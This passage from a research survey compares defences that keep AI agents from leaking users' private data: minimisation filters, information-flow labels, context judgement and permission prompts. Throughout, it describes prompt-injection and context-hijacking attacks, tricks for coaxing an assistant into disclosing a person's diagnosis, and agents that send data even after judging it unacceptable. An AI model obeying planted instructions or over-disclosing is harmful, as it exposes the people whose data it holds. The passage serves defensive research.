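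The researchers tried several criteria for these decisions. The criterion for data minimisation is whether the fact is necessary to complete the task. On 389 tasks, they compared this criterion with no protection and with a general instruction to respect privacy. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent disclosed a protected fact.

| Agent's model | No protection | Privacy instruction | Filter for data minimisation |
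|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.4% | 27.1% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.8% | 53.9% | 22.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 54.8% | 52.1% | 18.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 46.5% | 44.5% | 18.6% |
| Gemini-Flash-2.5 | 40.3% | 37.6% | 18.7% |
| Average | 46.8% | 43.0% | 19.7% |

Average helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 3, was 2.60 without the filter and 2.59 with it. A filter that looked only for other people's identifying information was less effective, at 26.5%, which suggests that detecting personal data can't replace checking whether the task needs them.

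These results are the best support for leaving the agent as it is. The rates for the five models range over 25 percentage points without the filter, but are within four points of each other with it. A separate test, using a different criterion, compared two agents and two filtering models. Changing the filtering model altered the leak rate by 6 to 10 points, while changing the agent made no significant difference. An organisation could therefore choose an agent for its other abilities and improve privacy by improving the filter.

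The privacy instruction had only a weak effect, whereas instructions almost eliminated silent leaks in Fu and Fu's tests. The tests used different wording, tasks and measures, so we can't tell which result is typical, but the difference suggests that instructions alone may not prevent leaks reliably.

The filter still let a leak through in about one task in five, partly because the second model failed to list more than a quarter of the protected facts that the agent had read, and the filter cannot hold back a fact that is not on its list. In at least one task, the filter removed too much detail, generalising a message repeatedly until it no longer answered the question. Three language models judged the leaks, and no person has checked their verdicts. The recipients were mostly people and groups reached through email, chat or posts, so the study provides less evidence about data that reach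 the companies behind the tools.

### What the filter itself sees

A program that decides what data may leave has to read the data first. PFirewall could do this on a small computer in the home. In Wang and Zhang's tests, GPT-5.4 did the filtering for every agent in the main comparison, so it processed whatever the agents read. ToolMinimize's optional check sends the sensitive items to GPT-4o. If the agent runs on another company's model, a hosted filter gives the user's data to one more company to keep it from others. A model on the user's own machine would avoid this, but none of these studies tested how well a small model would filter the data.

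Filters may also keep records. Oswal's system writes every decision to a permanent log so that auditors can check it. A log of full tool calls would accumulate the data the filter was meant to protect, so the system reduces the arguments inside the customer's own software before they reach the part that makes the decision. A table sorts the fields into three groups. Some, such as the number of attachments, pass unchanged. Others are reduced, so that an email address becomes only its domain, which is enough to decide whether an agent may write to someone outside the company. The rest are withheld, as is any field the table does not mention.

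For the auditors, the customer's software computes a digest of the full arguments before reducing them. A digest is a short code that changes if anything in the original changes. The log does not contain the original arguments, but someone who later obtains them can check whether they match the log.

Of the 19 fields in the company's reference set, 11 pass unchanged, six pass in reduced form, and two, an email's subject and a payment memo, are blocked. The table is simple enough for a person to check line by line. It is also static, so it cannot, for example, treat a field as sensitive only when the recipient is outside the company. Oswal expects customers to need rules like this and has no solution yet.

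## The case for tracking data through the agent's whole run

A filter that reads only the finished tool call has to recognise private data after the model has reworded it, which is difficult for both Dong and colleagues' monitor and ArguShield. The alternative is to record what the agent reads and carry that record through to whatever it writes. The monitor then needs only the record that Ana's calendar was in the model's context when it wrote her note, and doesn't have to find the divorce lawyer in the text.

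Supporters think a reference monitor for agents needs to track data through the whole run. PFirewall could determine what a smart-home reading meant from the field it arrived in, but a sentence in a notes field could have come from anywhere, and a monitor can identify its source only from its history. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and security firms, argues that agents need this kind of tracking as well as access controls.

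### One file, one summary, one email

Suppose Alex asks an agent to read a file of quarterly sales figures and email a summary. Only Alex and Priya may read the file. The monitor labels the agent's context with the people allowed to read it and lets the agent email only those people. The names come from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which describes a similar case in which data leaks from an inbox.

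| Step | Who may read the context | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alex's request arrives | Anyone | |
| The agent reads the file | Alex, Priya | |
| The model writes a summary | Alex, Priya | The summary gets the same label |
| Email the summary to Priya | Alex, Priya | Allowed |
| Email the summary to Marco | Alex, Priya | Blocked, or Alex has to approve it |
| Email Marco "Lunch at noon?" | Alex, Priya | Blocked, or Alex has to approve it |

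The lunch invitation contains nothing from the file, but the monitor cannot verify that. A language model processes its whole context together, so any word it writes may depend on any part of what it read. Even "noon" could reflect a meeting mentioned in the file. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) therefore give a model's output the combined label of every message and tool description it received. To drop one of those labels, the monitor would have to assume that the labeled text had no influence on the output, and a wrong assumption would let the data out.

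The context's label can therefore only get stricter as the agent reads more, which security researchers call label creep. If the agent also opens an email that only Alex and Marco may read, it can no longer write to Priya or Marco without asking Alex.

Most of these systems also label data as trusted or untrusted to guard against prompt injection, the kind of planted instructions that Progent blocks. A typical policy allows payments and other consequential actions only while the context is trusted. Reading a single email from a stranger can make the context untrusted and block the rest of the task.

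### FIDES: variables the planner cannot read

Costa and colleagues built FIDES at Microsoft to reduce label creep. Its planner, the model that chooses the next step, does not see most of the restricted data the agent fetches. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the context has, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES fills in the contents just before the call. For a request to summarise three emails and send the summary to someone on Slack, the steps are:

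```
read_emails(number=3)                           -> #read_emails_0
query_llm("Summarize ...", #read_emails_0)      -> #query_llm_0
send_message(to=user, message=#query_llm_0)
```

The second step uses a separate "quarantined" model that has no tools and whose answer goes into another variable. Instructions hidden in an email could make this model produce an empty summary, but they could not make the planner send the emails to a stranger, because the planner never reads the emails. Before each call, a policy engine outside both models checks the labels of the call and its arguments. For example, it can require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the message.

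Some tasks require the planner to know what the data contain. For example, Alex may want a calendar entry only if someone has asked for a meeting, so the planner has to check whether anyone has. It can open the variable, which adds the emails' label to the context and may block later steps. Or it can have the quarantined model answer yes or no and open only that answer. FIDES includes an answer's type in its label, so a policy can allow a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source on the grounds that one bit is too little to carry an instruction.

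Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, which was a current model at the time. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

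The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without checks and none against any agent with them. FIDES without checks still let 21 through. The protection therefore comes from the checks, and the variables restore some of the lost usefulness. On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks, but 34 points fewer than an unprotected one. With o1, a stronger model, its lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points.

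Many of the failures were by design. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file made the context untrusted, so the monitor blocked the payment, because it cannot distinguish a real bill from a planted one.

The results are weaker evidence about over-disclosure, where an agent volunteers too much to a legitimate recipient. In these tests, FIDES hid data from the planner only when they were untrusted, not when they were confidential, and AgentDojo's attackers try to take over the agent, which is a different problem. The guarantee also covers only data that the agent passes along directly, not what an observer could infer from its choice of tools.

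### CaMeL: the plan as a program

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) has the planner write its whole plan before the agent reads anything. Simon Willison proposed the two-model design in 2023 and had seen little progress against prompt injection since. He singled out the CaMeL paper as an exception in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

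Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a short example of such a plan, in which the agent looks up Bob's address in a chat channel and messages him:

```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = query_ai_assistant(
    f"Extract Bob's email from: {messages}", EmailAddress)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The planner writes this in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request. An interpreter runs it and records each value's sources and permitted readers. A hostile message in the channel could cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's, but it could not add a step to the plan. The interpreter's records would still show that the address came from a channel where outsiders can post. A policy for the messaging tool can refuse an address with that source before the last line runs.

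A plan written as a program shows where each value will go, which is the same advantage that filter code gave minTAP. But somebody has to write each tool's policy as a separate piece of Python, and Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's guarantees are only as good as those policies.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. However, Kolluri and colleagues say that defences of this kind, including FIDES and CaMeL, cut task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

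Later work has mostly tried to make the plan easier to check. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even restricted Python is hard to analyse, partly because errors can change the order in which a program's steps run, and recommends a purpose-built language. SPA, the system by Girrens and Wang, uses such a language, with only six kinds of step. It checks the whole plan before any tool runs, and keeps the labels on results that the agent saves for later requests. On AgentDojo, no attack of the kind they tested succeeded, but the label checks cut task completion from 53% to 29%. The checks mainly rejected plans that fed outside data into an action requiring trusted input, as many legitimate tasks do.

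Nikolaou and colleagues check CaMeL's plans against rules about the order of events, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If a plan breaks a rule, their system describes the offending sequence to the planner so it can repair the plan. SPA deliberately doesn't do this, because a planner that keeps revising an unsafe plan might eventually get it accepted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) is about prompt injections that spread from one agent to another.

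FIDES has also been added to products, at least as an experiment. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add label checks to the command-line version of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. Users have to switch the checks on, and Copilot enforces policies only for selected tools on GitHub's MCP server. That server can now attach labels to its results. It puts them in MCP's general-purpose metadata fields because the protocol has no standard for labels yet. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a kit for building agents, also includes a version of FIDES.

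### GAAP: the model's provider as a recipient

GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy) trusts neither the user's prompt nor the planning model, whereas FIDES and CaMeL trust both. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) assumes an adversary who sees all of the model's input, controls all of its output, and runs some or all of the outside services. This covers a hijacked agent, a model error and a dishonest model provider. The provider therefore counts as a recipient and gets private data only with the user's permission. GAAP guarantees only confidentiality, so it would not stop an agent from booking the wrong flight.

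Suppose the user asks the agent to check in for a flight. GAAP handles the request as follows:

1. The model receives the request, descriptions of the tools and the names of the user's stored data, such as "date of birth", but not the values.
2. It writes a Python program for the task.
3. GAAP analyses the program to find out which private data could reach each tool call. A stored value has its name as a label, and a tool's result has a label for the call that produced it, such as the path of the file it read.
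4. GAAP runs the program. Before each call it looks up whether the user has allowed these data to go to this recipient, and asks if there is no answer on record.
5. It saves the answer for next time, and logs the disclosure.

The prompt goes to the provider unprotected, so users have to keep private data out of it. For example, they should ask "Given my age, am I eligible to vote?" and leave the age itself in GAAP's store.

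A program written in advance cannot always finish the task. In one of the paper's examples, the user wants a report completed and emailed to a manager. The program reads the report and uses a quarantined model to check whether anything is missing. If so, it passes the report to the main model, which writes a second program to fill the gaps. Both steps disclose the report to a model, so both need permission. The ability to write a second program lets GAAP carry out a task written in a file, which CaMeL cannot do because it runs one program per request.

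A service can also send back data it received earlier. An airline's confirmation may include the passport number the user gave at check-in. GAAP checks its log of past disclosures and treats the confirmation as possibly containing anything the airline has received. In one test, the agent was to email the contents of a remote database that already held a secret file. GAAP prompted for permission to send the recipient that file, which a user might well have forgotten putting there.

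GAAP needs annotations describing each tool so that it can ask about sharing one file with one email address. Without them, it would ask whether to share the entire file system with everyone reachable by email. Stanley and colleagues wrote annotations for ten MCP servers and hope that volunteers will write and vet the rest. GAAP relies on the annotations being correct, so a wrong one could hide a leak.

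### What GAAP costs

The researchers tested GAAP with GPT-5 on 20 tasks, mostly adapted from other sources, against three planted instructions. One told the agent to add the user's social security number to every tool call. This attack succeeded in 75% of tasks with an unprotected agent, in 15% when a second model judged each call, and in none with GAAP. Another told the agent to put the social security number wherever a phone number belonged. The judging model missed this every time, and so did Conseca, a system in which an isolated model writes the policy. GAAP always stopped it because it labels the number by where it was stored, not by what it looks like. That attack was possible in only a tenth of the tasks, but it shows that tracking can catch leaks that a filter inspecting text misses.

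On the same 20 tasks, GAAP completed 76% and the unprotected agent 81%. Stanley and colleagues call the loss insignificant, but the gap was three times as large on AgentDojo, where GAAP completed 64.6% and the unprotected agent 80.1%. CaMeL also completed 64.6% of AgentDojo with one attempt at writing its program, and 71.0% with up to ten. AgentDojo is probably the fairer guide, since Stanley and colleagues adapted their own 20 tasks to GAAP by moving private data out of the prompts. Time and money are minor concerns, as GAAP took 13% longer than the unprotected agent and cost slightly less.

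The questions are a bigger burden. Over 20 tasks, GAAP interrupted the user 39 times to ask for 55 permissions, while Conseca interrupted five times. Saving the user's answers cut GAAP's interruptions by about a third, from 58. The number should fall further as a user returns to the same services, but a new user is interrupted about twice per task. Stanley and colleagues suggest that an AI model might eventually answer on the user's behalf, though GAAP would then lose its guarantee.

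### People who talk the agent into a disclosure

An outsider may not need to plant instructions to get private facts out of a personal assistant. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) introduces three ways to do it through ordinary requests. In the paper's running example, Emily wants her ex-husband Mark's mental-health diagnosis, which Jane's agent knows.

- Emily shares a page for joint notes with a blank section for Jane, and the agent fills it in.
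- She lists true and false facts about Mark and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The entries it leaves are the true ones.
- She asks by email for the single word "completed", while a shared page tells the agent to write the details there.

An agent with detailed instructions to check identities and get consent leaked 52%, 76% and 44% of the protected items respectively under these attacks, compared with 2% to 3% under older ones. The instructions apply when somebody requests information, and the agent did not recognise that anyone had.

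Shim and colleagues' system, FlowSeal, takes that decision away from the agent. Someone registers the sensitive records in advance, with their owners and permitted recipients, and FlowSeal tracks which of them the agent reads. Code outside the model intercepts everything the agent writes or shares. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a separate model compares the text with the relevant records and labels it "safe" or "blocked". Leakage from the three attacks fell to 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2%. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion trick obtained 35% of the items from an agent using PrivacyChecker and none from one using FlowSeal.

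FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless requests, close to the 75.9% completed by the best instruction-based defence, but none of those requests required protected data. When a request did require it and the owner was willing to consent, FlowSeal completed the disclosure only 33% of the time, against 61% to 86% for the other defences. One reason is that its agent asked for consent less often.

Another test shows how much FlowSeal depends on the separate model. When the researchers made it always answer "blocked", the agent completed no harmless requests. Owners ignored requests for consent in this test, so the agent had no other way to proceed. Even so, labels alone would have been useless here. When the model always answered "safe", leakage from the shared-page attack rose to 25%. Shim and colleagues prove that FlowSeal never releases protected data to an outsider unless the separate model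 makes a mistake, which is a much weaker guarantee than GAAP's.

### Fewer interruptions

Kolluri and colleagues think studies of tracking overstate its drawbacks. An unprotected agent does well on AgentDojo because nobody has to approve its payments and messages, whereas real products such as GitHub Copilot stop and ask before consequential actions. Labels can show that some of those actions are safe to take without asking. The researchers therefore count how often a person has to step in during the tasks an agent completes.

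With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the benchmark. One that asked only when a label check failed needed 32, and FIDES needed 19. Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner is given the labels and policies and must justify opening a variable. With o4-mini, Prudentia cut approvals from 36.8 to 19.2, while task completion fell from 75.7% to 73.2%. With o3-mini, it completed 59% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for the agent that always asked.

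Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for data instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten chores, the user can declare the email trustworthy once and let the agent do all ten. Kolluri and colleagues also considered letting users lower a confidential document's secrecy label once, but left this option out because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation. Vouching therefore reduces how often the user is asked whether to trust incoming data, but not how often they are asked who should receive private data.

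Costa and colleagues' policy for outgoing data also leaves room for over-disclosure. It allows a message if every recipient may read the data, or if the agent decided in a trusted context to send it. Microsoft's sample policy for its chat service Teams does the same. Costa and colleagues reason that without untrusted text, one can assume a disclosure is intentional. But AgentCIScope's agents disclosed protected facts in a third or more of tasks with nobody attacking them. If Ana's calendar and referral letter count as trusted, a monitor with this policy would let the note about her lawyer through. Requiring both conditions would stop the note, but it would also block many more calls.

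### Labels through a language model

The main objection to tracking is that nobody knows how to carry labels through a language model accurately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which favours tracking, calls this an open problem. For now, a system can only give the model's output every label on its inputs. After enough steps, all the data has every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one piece of data from another.

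One reply is to arrange the work so that less data gets mixed together. FIDES does this with variables, and a developer could also divide a task among several agents that each see only part of the data. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated such teams on thousands of artificial tasks. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced a "sensitive" label or ran under one. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly instead of through a coordinator, when there were more agents, and when a few agents handled all the sensitive tools. But more agents can mean many more connections to monitor, and even the ideal arrangement did not stop the spread. The simulation used no language model, so it shows how far labels spread but not how often real work fails.

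Another reply is to estimate which inputs influenced an answer. Costa and colleagues mention a method that identifies the messages behind a response and generates it again from those alone. This justifies a looser label, because the model no longer sees the other messages. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which tries to detect whether data from a source reached a given tool call. On TaintBench, the paper's own benchmark, NeuroTaint found 94% of such flows, and 92% of its alarms were correct, compared with 54% and 51% for FIDES.

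The low detection rate for FIDES is odd, because a system that combines all labels should raise too many alarms and miss very little. Part of the explanation may be that TaintBench includes data that move between sessions, which FIDES does not follow. NeuroTaint's own misses, which matter more here, were mostly flows between sessions and flows that kept the meaning but changed the wording, as in Ana's note. A tracker that misses 6% of flows may be a good detector, but it does not offer the certainty that was the main reason to prefer tracking to a filter.

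The position paper suggests further research on labels that measure how much an output reveals about each input, on removing inputs to see whether the agent's behaviour changes, and on examining the model's internal workings. None of these is ready to use, so for now practical systems need exceptions, in which a person or a rule approves a particular release. GAAP provides them by asking questions and FlowSeal by using a separate model, and both lose some of what strict labels would guarantee.

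### Permission to send and the amount sent

Even with perfect tracking, a label check could determine only whether a recipient may have data from a given source, not how much of that data the task needs. So it would not stop the agent from pasting Ana's whole referral letter into the booking.

GAAP has the same limitation. Its permissions specify a data item and a recipient, but not a purpose. To book Ana's session, the agent must find a free hour in her calendar, so GAAP would prompt Ana for permission to send calendar data to the clinic. If she agrees, the agent can also send the sentence about her lawyer, because it has the same label as the free hour. Unless she allowed this "just once", the agent could also send the clinic calendar data at her next booking without another prompt.

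The typed answers in FIDES offer a partial solution. If the quarantined model has to answer with a clock time, it cannot mention a lawyer. A policy could then let the clinic receive times derived from the calendar but no text. This comes close to what Antignac and colleagues mean by a minimiser, because the clinic would learn little more than the booking requires. Costa and colleagues introduced typed answers partly for such releases but left them out of the AgentDojo tests, so there is no evidence yet on how often they would be enough.

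They would not be enough for text that a person has to read. If the physiotherapist needs a sentence about the torn cartilage, the answer has to be free text, which could also mention the antidepressant. The labels can show that the sentence came from the referral letter, but a rewriting filter like ToolMinimize, or Ana herself, still has to select which part to send.

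## The case for judging each disclosure by its context

Some researchers conclude that no rule written in advance can determine which part of Ana's referral letter to send, so a language model or the user has to judge each disclosure as it comes up.

The argument starts from contextual integrity. Most customers would accept a shop giving their phone number to a courier who needs it to arrange a delivery, but would mind if the shop gave it to an advertiser. A rule against sending phone numbers would delay the delivery, and a rule allowing it would let the advertiser have the number too. A developer could write separate rules for couriers and advertisers, but would then need one for every combination of data, recipient and purpose, including those nobody has thought of yet.

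In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) listed 26 facts about a person, such as age and allergies, and eight tasks, such as booking a restaurant table or answering a recruiter's questions. A language model, Gemini Ultra, labelled which facts were appropriate to share in each task. It labelled six facts inappropriate in all eight tasks and none appropriate in all eight, while the other 20 depended on the task. Even for those six, a fixed ban on sharing would be a poor rule, because they include the person's address, which seems unshareable only because none of the tasks was a delivery.

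### AirGapAgent

A recipient can mislead an agent that decides by context by lying about the context. If an agent will discuss a user's health with a doctor, for example, a dishonest restaurant can try to pose as a doctor. Bagdasarian and colleagues call this context hijacking. The lie doesn't have to be plausible. In one of their examples, the restaurant's message claimed that aliens would attack Earth unless the agent revealed the user's age.

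AirGapAgent divides the work between two language models:

1. The user sets a task, such as booking a table at a particular restaurant, before the agent contacts anyone.
2. The minimiser, a model with its own prompt, receives the task, the user's data and a general directive, such as to share what the goal requires. It gives a reason for or against sharing each item, then outputs the items it allows.
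3. A second model talks to the restaurant, with access only to those items.
4. If the restaurant asks for anything else, the second model cannot supply it. The request can go to the user, who may release that one item.

Let *t* be the task, *U* the user's data, *q* the restaurant's question, *M* the minimiser and *A* the model that answers. An ordinary agent and AirGapAgent respond as follows:

Ordinary agent: *A*(*q*, *t*, *U*)

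AirGapAgent: *A*(*q*, *t*, *M*(*t*, *U*))

The minimiser *M* does not take the question *q* as input, so nothing the restaurant writes can affect what *M* releases. A false story may still mislead the second model, but that model can reveal only *M*(*t*, *U*). Bagdasarian and colleagues compare this separation to a reference monitor that enforces least privilege, except that a language model decides what the task needs.

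They tested the design on 20 invented people, using models from early 2024 or before. The table shows the share of private facts each agent withheld and the share of appropriate facts it gave to an honest recipient.

| Model | Withheld, honest recipient, ordinary agent | Withheld under attack, ordinary agent | Withheld under attack, AirGapAgent | Appropriate facts shared, ordinary agent | Appropriate facts shared, AirGapAgent |
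|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94% | 45% | 97% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 38% | 92% | 74% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 31% | 87% | 80% | 79% |
| Mistral Large | 89% | 35% | 91% | 87% | 83% |

A single misleading question removed most of the ordinary agents' protection. The separation restored it but made the agents somewhat less useful. The figures for Gemini Ultra probably overstate its performance, since the same model wrote the labels. They also come from multiple-choice questions on the easier facts and tasks. On the full set, AirGapAgent with Gemini Ultra withheld 93% under attack in multiple-choice questions, but 84% when it answered in its own words.

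The users' data were pairs of labels and values, such as "dietary restrictions: peanut allergy". But Ana's calendar and referral letter are prose. A minimiser that keeps or drops whole items would have the same difficulty with them as minTAP has with an email's subject line.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, also question the assumption that the user's task settles the context in advance. They point out that agents now carry out long tasks in which a message from someone else can legitimately change what they should do, such as an email reporting that a department head has approved a refund. A system that blocks such messages will ignore real approvals along with forged ones. Newer models still have this problem. Attacks that adapted the context to an email assistant succeeded 97% of the time, while fixed attacks on the same assistant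 had succeeded less than 1% of the time.

### PrivacyChecker

AirGapAgent judges the data before the conversation starts, while PrivacyChecker judges it when the agent is about to send something. PrivacyChecker, a system by Wang and colleagues, cut GPT-4o's leak rate to about a quarter.

When asked directly, a model classed private details as sensitive 98% of the time, but it leaked them in 33% of cases when it had a message to write. In those cases, its written reasoning was about finishing the task and rarely mentioned privacy. PrivacyChecker therefore has the agent write out its privacy judgement before it writes the message. For each flow on its list, the agent names the sender, recipient, subject, type and terms, then answers yes or no to sharing and gives a short reason.

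In Ana's booking, the sender would be her agent, the recipient the clinic's booking desk and the subject Ana herself. The rest of the list might look like this:

| Type of information | Terms | Share? |
|---|---|---|
| Free from 15:00 | To fix an appointment | Yes |
| Torn cartilage in the knee | So that the clinic books the right session | Yes |
| Antidepressant | For treatment, not for booking | No |
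| Meeting with a divorce lawyer | None that the clinic has a part in | No |

Writing out the judgement reduces leaks. When the researchers left out this step, GPT-4o's leak rate rose from 8% to 11%, and the smaller Qwen3-14B's rose from 16% to 31%. Listing the flows correctly also helps, since giving GPT-4o the right list cut its rate to 4%.

Wang and colleagues examined the 36 leaks that remained when they tested another model, DeepSeek-R1. In 18, the model listed the information flow but wrongly classified it as acceptable. In 11, it correctly classified the flow as unacceptable but sent the information anyway. It missed the flow in three, and the other four involved errors by the model that scored the results.

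A developer can put PrivacyChecker in the agent's general instructions, in the description of the email tool, or in a separate tool that the agent must call before sending. With OpenAI's o3 and working Gmail and Notion tools, the leak rate was 26% without PrivacyChecker and 5% to 9% with it in any of these places. It helped less in longer workflows. In 36 tasks that used three tools and a second agent, the rate fell only from 29% to 17%, mostly because the agent missed flows or described them vaguely.

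### Training the agent's own judgement

If agents can identify private information but still disclose it, training might correct this. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried this with human judgements in *PrivacyAlign*. They generated 1,350 scenarios in which current models leak, and showed people two possible responses to each. The 599 annotators marked whether a response leaked something sensitive or left out something the task needed, said which response they preferred, and explained why.

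The researchers then trained small models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs. For each scenario, the model wrote four responses, and a judge compared them in pairs. The judge was a frozen copy of the model from before this training, but its prompt included the annotators' labels and explanations for the two original responses. A penalty for very short responses kept the model from avoiding leaks by saying almost nothing. For comparison, the researchers trained models with a separate reward model, which had learned to predict the annotators' preferences and leak labels but did not see their comments on the scenario it was scoring.

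The table shows results on 200 test scenarios, without any privacy instruction.

| Model | Leaked | Left out needed information | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, before training | 56% | 53% | 19% |
| Trained with the annotators' comments | 29% | 51% | 33% |
| Trained with the reward model | 28% | 62% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 75% | 41% | 13% |
| Trained with the annotators' comments | 41% | 49% | 28% |
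| Trained with the reward model | 47% | 59% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 23% | 18% | 63% |

Training with the annotators' comments nearly halved the leaks of both small models. Nemotron remained as helpful as before, but Qwen left out needed information in 8% more of the scenarios. Training with the reward model mainly made both models share less, probably because the reward model's training covered leaks but not omissions. Even the best of the trained models leaked information or left out something needed two-thirds of the time.

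The scenarios are deliberately hard, so the leak rates do not represent ordinary use. GPT-5.5 was also one of the two models that scored the results, including its own. Still, its lead suggests that general ability helps at least as much as this kind of training. Instructing it to protect privacy lowered its leak rate further, to 14.5%.

*PrivAct* (2026) reports a smaller trade-off on PrivacyLens, an older benchmark. Its trained agents leaked about 12 percentage points less than agents using a flow-control method, and their average helpfulness was 86.3%, compared with 86.9% for the flow-control agents. But Tamber and colleagues could not reproduce the training because PrivAct's models and training data had not been released. They also object that the training relies on lists of sensitive items instead of people's judgements.

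### Asking the user

People have a better claim than a model to decide what happens to their own data. ArguShield and GAAP both ask the user about some disclosures. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, explain why the two usual ways of asking don't suit an agent. A phone app can request permissions at installation because its developer knows what it will use, but an agent works out what it needs as it goes. Asking at the moment of use works on phones because apps request only a handful of things, but an agent may need several pieces of data for a single task, and people tire of prompts.

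Wu and colleagues therefore studied whether software could learn a user's decisions. They had 205 people train an imaginary assistant on a website. Each person answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools, choosing from "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" and "never share". Five of the questions included data that the tool did not need, and every question came with a warning that it might include such data.

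Several factors affected the answers:

- The kind of task. Participants chose "always share" for 56% of entertainment data but 22% of financial data.
- The data. They withheld social security numbers 46% of the time, but gave tools the name of their online workspace unnecessarily in 89% of cases.
- The person. Older participants chose "always share" less often, and people familiar with AI chose it more.
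- The agent's mistakes. The share of participants who never chose "always share" was 17% when requests contained only necessary data and 26% when they also contained unnecessary data.

Participants were poor at judging what a tool needed. None got every decision right, and sharing too much was much more common than sharing too little. They shared unnecessary data 78% of the time when they mistook it for necessary, and still shared it 38% of the time when they correctly recognised it as unnecessary. User approval therefore doesn't guarantee that only necessary data is sent, even when people understand the request.

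### Predicting what the user would say

Individual participants made fairly consistent choices, especially within one kind of task, and many chose similarly to one another. Wu and colleagues used both patterns to predict decisions, giving OpenAI's o3-mini model a participant's background and earlier choices, along with recommendations based on people who had made similar choices.

The predictions were right 85.1% of the time. They wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that the participant would have refused, and wrongly refused 14.8% of those the participant would have granted. When the system acted only on high-confidence predictions, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it decided just 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user.

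About 69% of the decisions in the data were to share, so a program that always said yes would have been right that often, though it would also have granted every request that people refused. With no history of the user's choices, the system was right 66.9% of the time. One to four earlier queries raised this to 77.7%, so most of the system's value comes from knowing the particular person.

The test also left out every "ask me next time" answer, where people had not settled on a rule. The errors were concentrated in important data. The system wrongly refused payment details 87.5% of the time and personal identification numbers 72%, so an agent relying on it would often be unable to pay for what it was booking. For social tools, it instead granted 23% of the requests that people would have refused.

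Suppose a user's agent makes 20 such requests a day. Asking the user about all of them would be tiresome, but full automation would get about three wrong every day. If the system decided only the requests it could predict with high confidence, it would make a mistake every three or four days, and the user would still have to answer about 15 requests a day. Wu and colleagues present their system as a proof of concept and suggest combining confident predictions with a way to revoke permissions and correct mistakes.

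A larger difficulty is that the system learns what people would allow, which is often more than the tool needs. If a user is careless about sharing data, even a perfect prediction of their choices would allow too much. The prediction tests seem to have used only requests for necessary data, so they do not show whether the system would catch an agent that asks for more than it needs.

### Misleading the judge

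Anyone who can supply part of the context can try to influence a judgement based on it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian turn this into an informal impossibility argument. An attacker can claim whatever would make a disclosure appropriate, such as the department head's approval. If the agent cannot check such claims, it must either accept false ones or reject true ones. Even an agent that identifies the sender, recipient and terms correctly may misjudge whether the disclosure serves the user. For example, a warning that an important client is about to leave could be a good reason to reply quickly, or it could be a trick.

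Agents also make mistakes when no attacker is involved. When a message in the tests contained several requests, agents treated permission for one as permission for another in up to 65% of cases.

The same argument applies to fixed rules, so it is not a reason to prefer them. A rule that never allows a disclosure blocks the legitimate cases, and a rule that allows it on some condition lets through anyone who can fake the condition. The argument is a reason to give the judge evidence from outside the message, for instance by looking up the approval in the company's own records. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian call for mechanisms of this kind.

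AirGapAgent limits the damage. Its minimiser makes mistakes, but the restaurant cannot cause them, and a successful lie can extract only what the minimiser had already released. The weak point is the request to the user in the last step, because a person can be deceived too.

### Checking the judge

Anderson required a monitor to be completely analysable, which no language model is, and Bagdasarian and colleagues acknowledge that their minimiser has no formal guarantees. Models can also be inconsistent. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, cite evidence that a model's verdict on a disclosure can change when someone rewords the question or reorders the possible answers. Dong and colleagues' monitor, by contrast, always treats the same call the same way.

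PrivacyChecker is a partial answer because it lists flows, verdicts and reasons for an auditor to read. But in 11 of the 36 leaks that Wang and colleagues examined, the agent ignored a correct verdict, so the verdicts are useful for enforcement only if something other than the agent carries them out.

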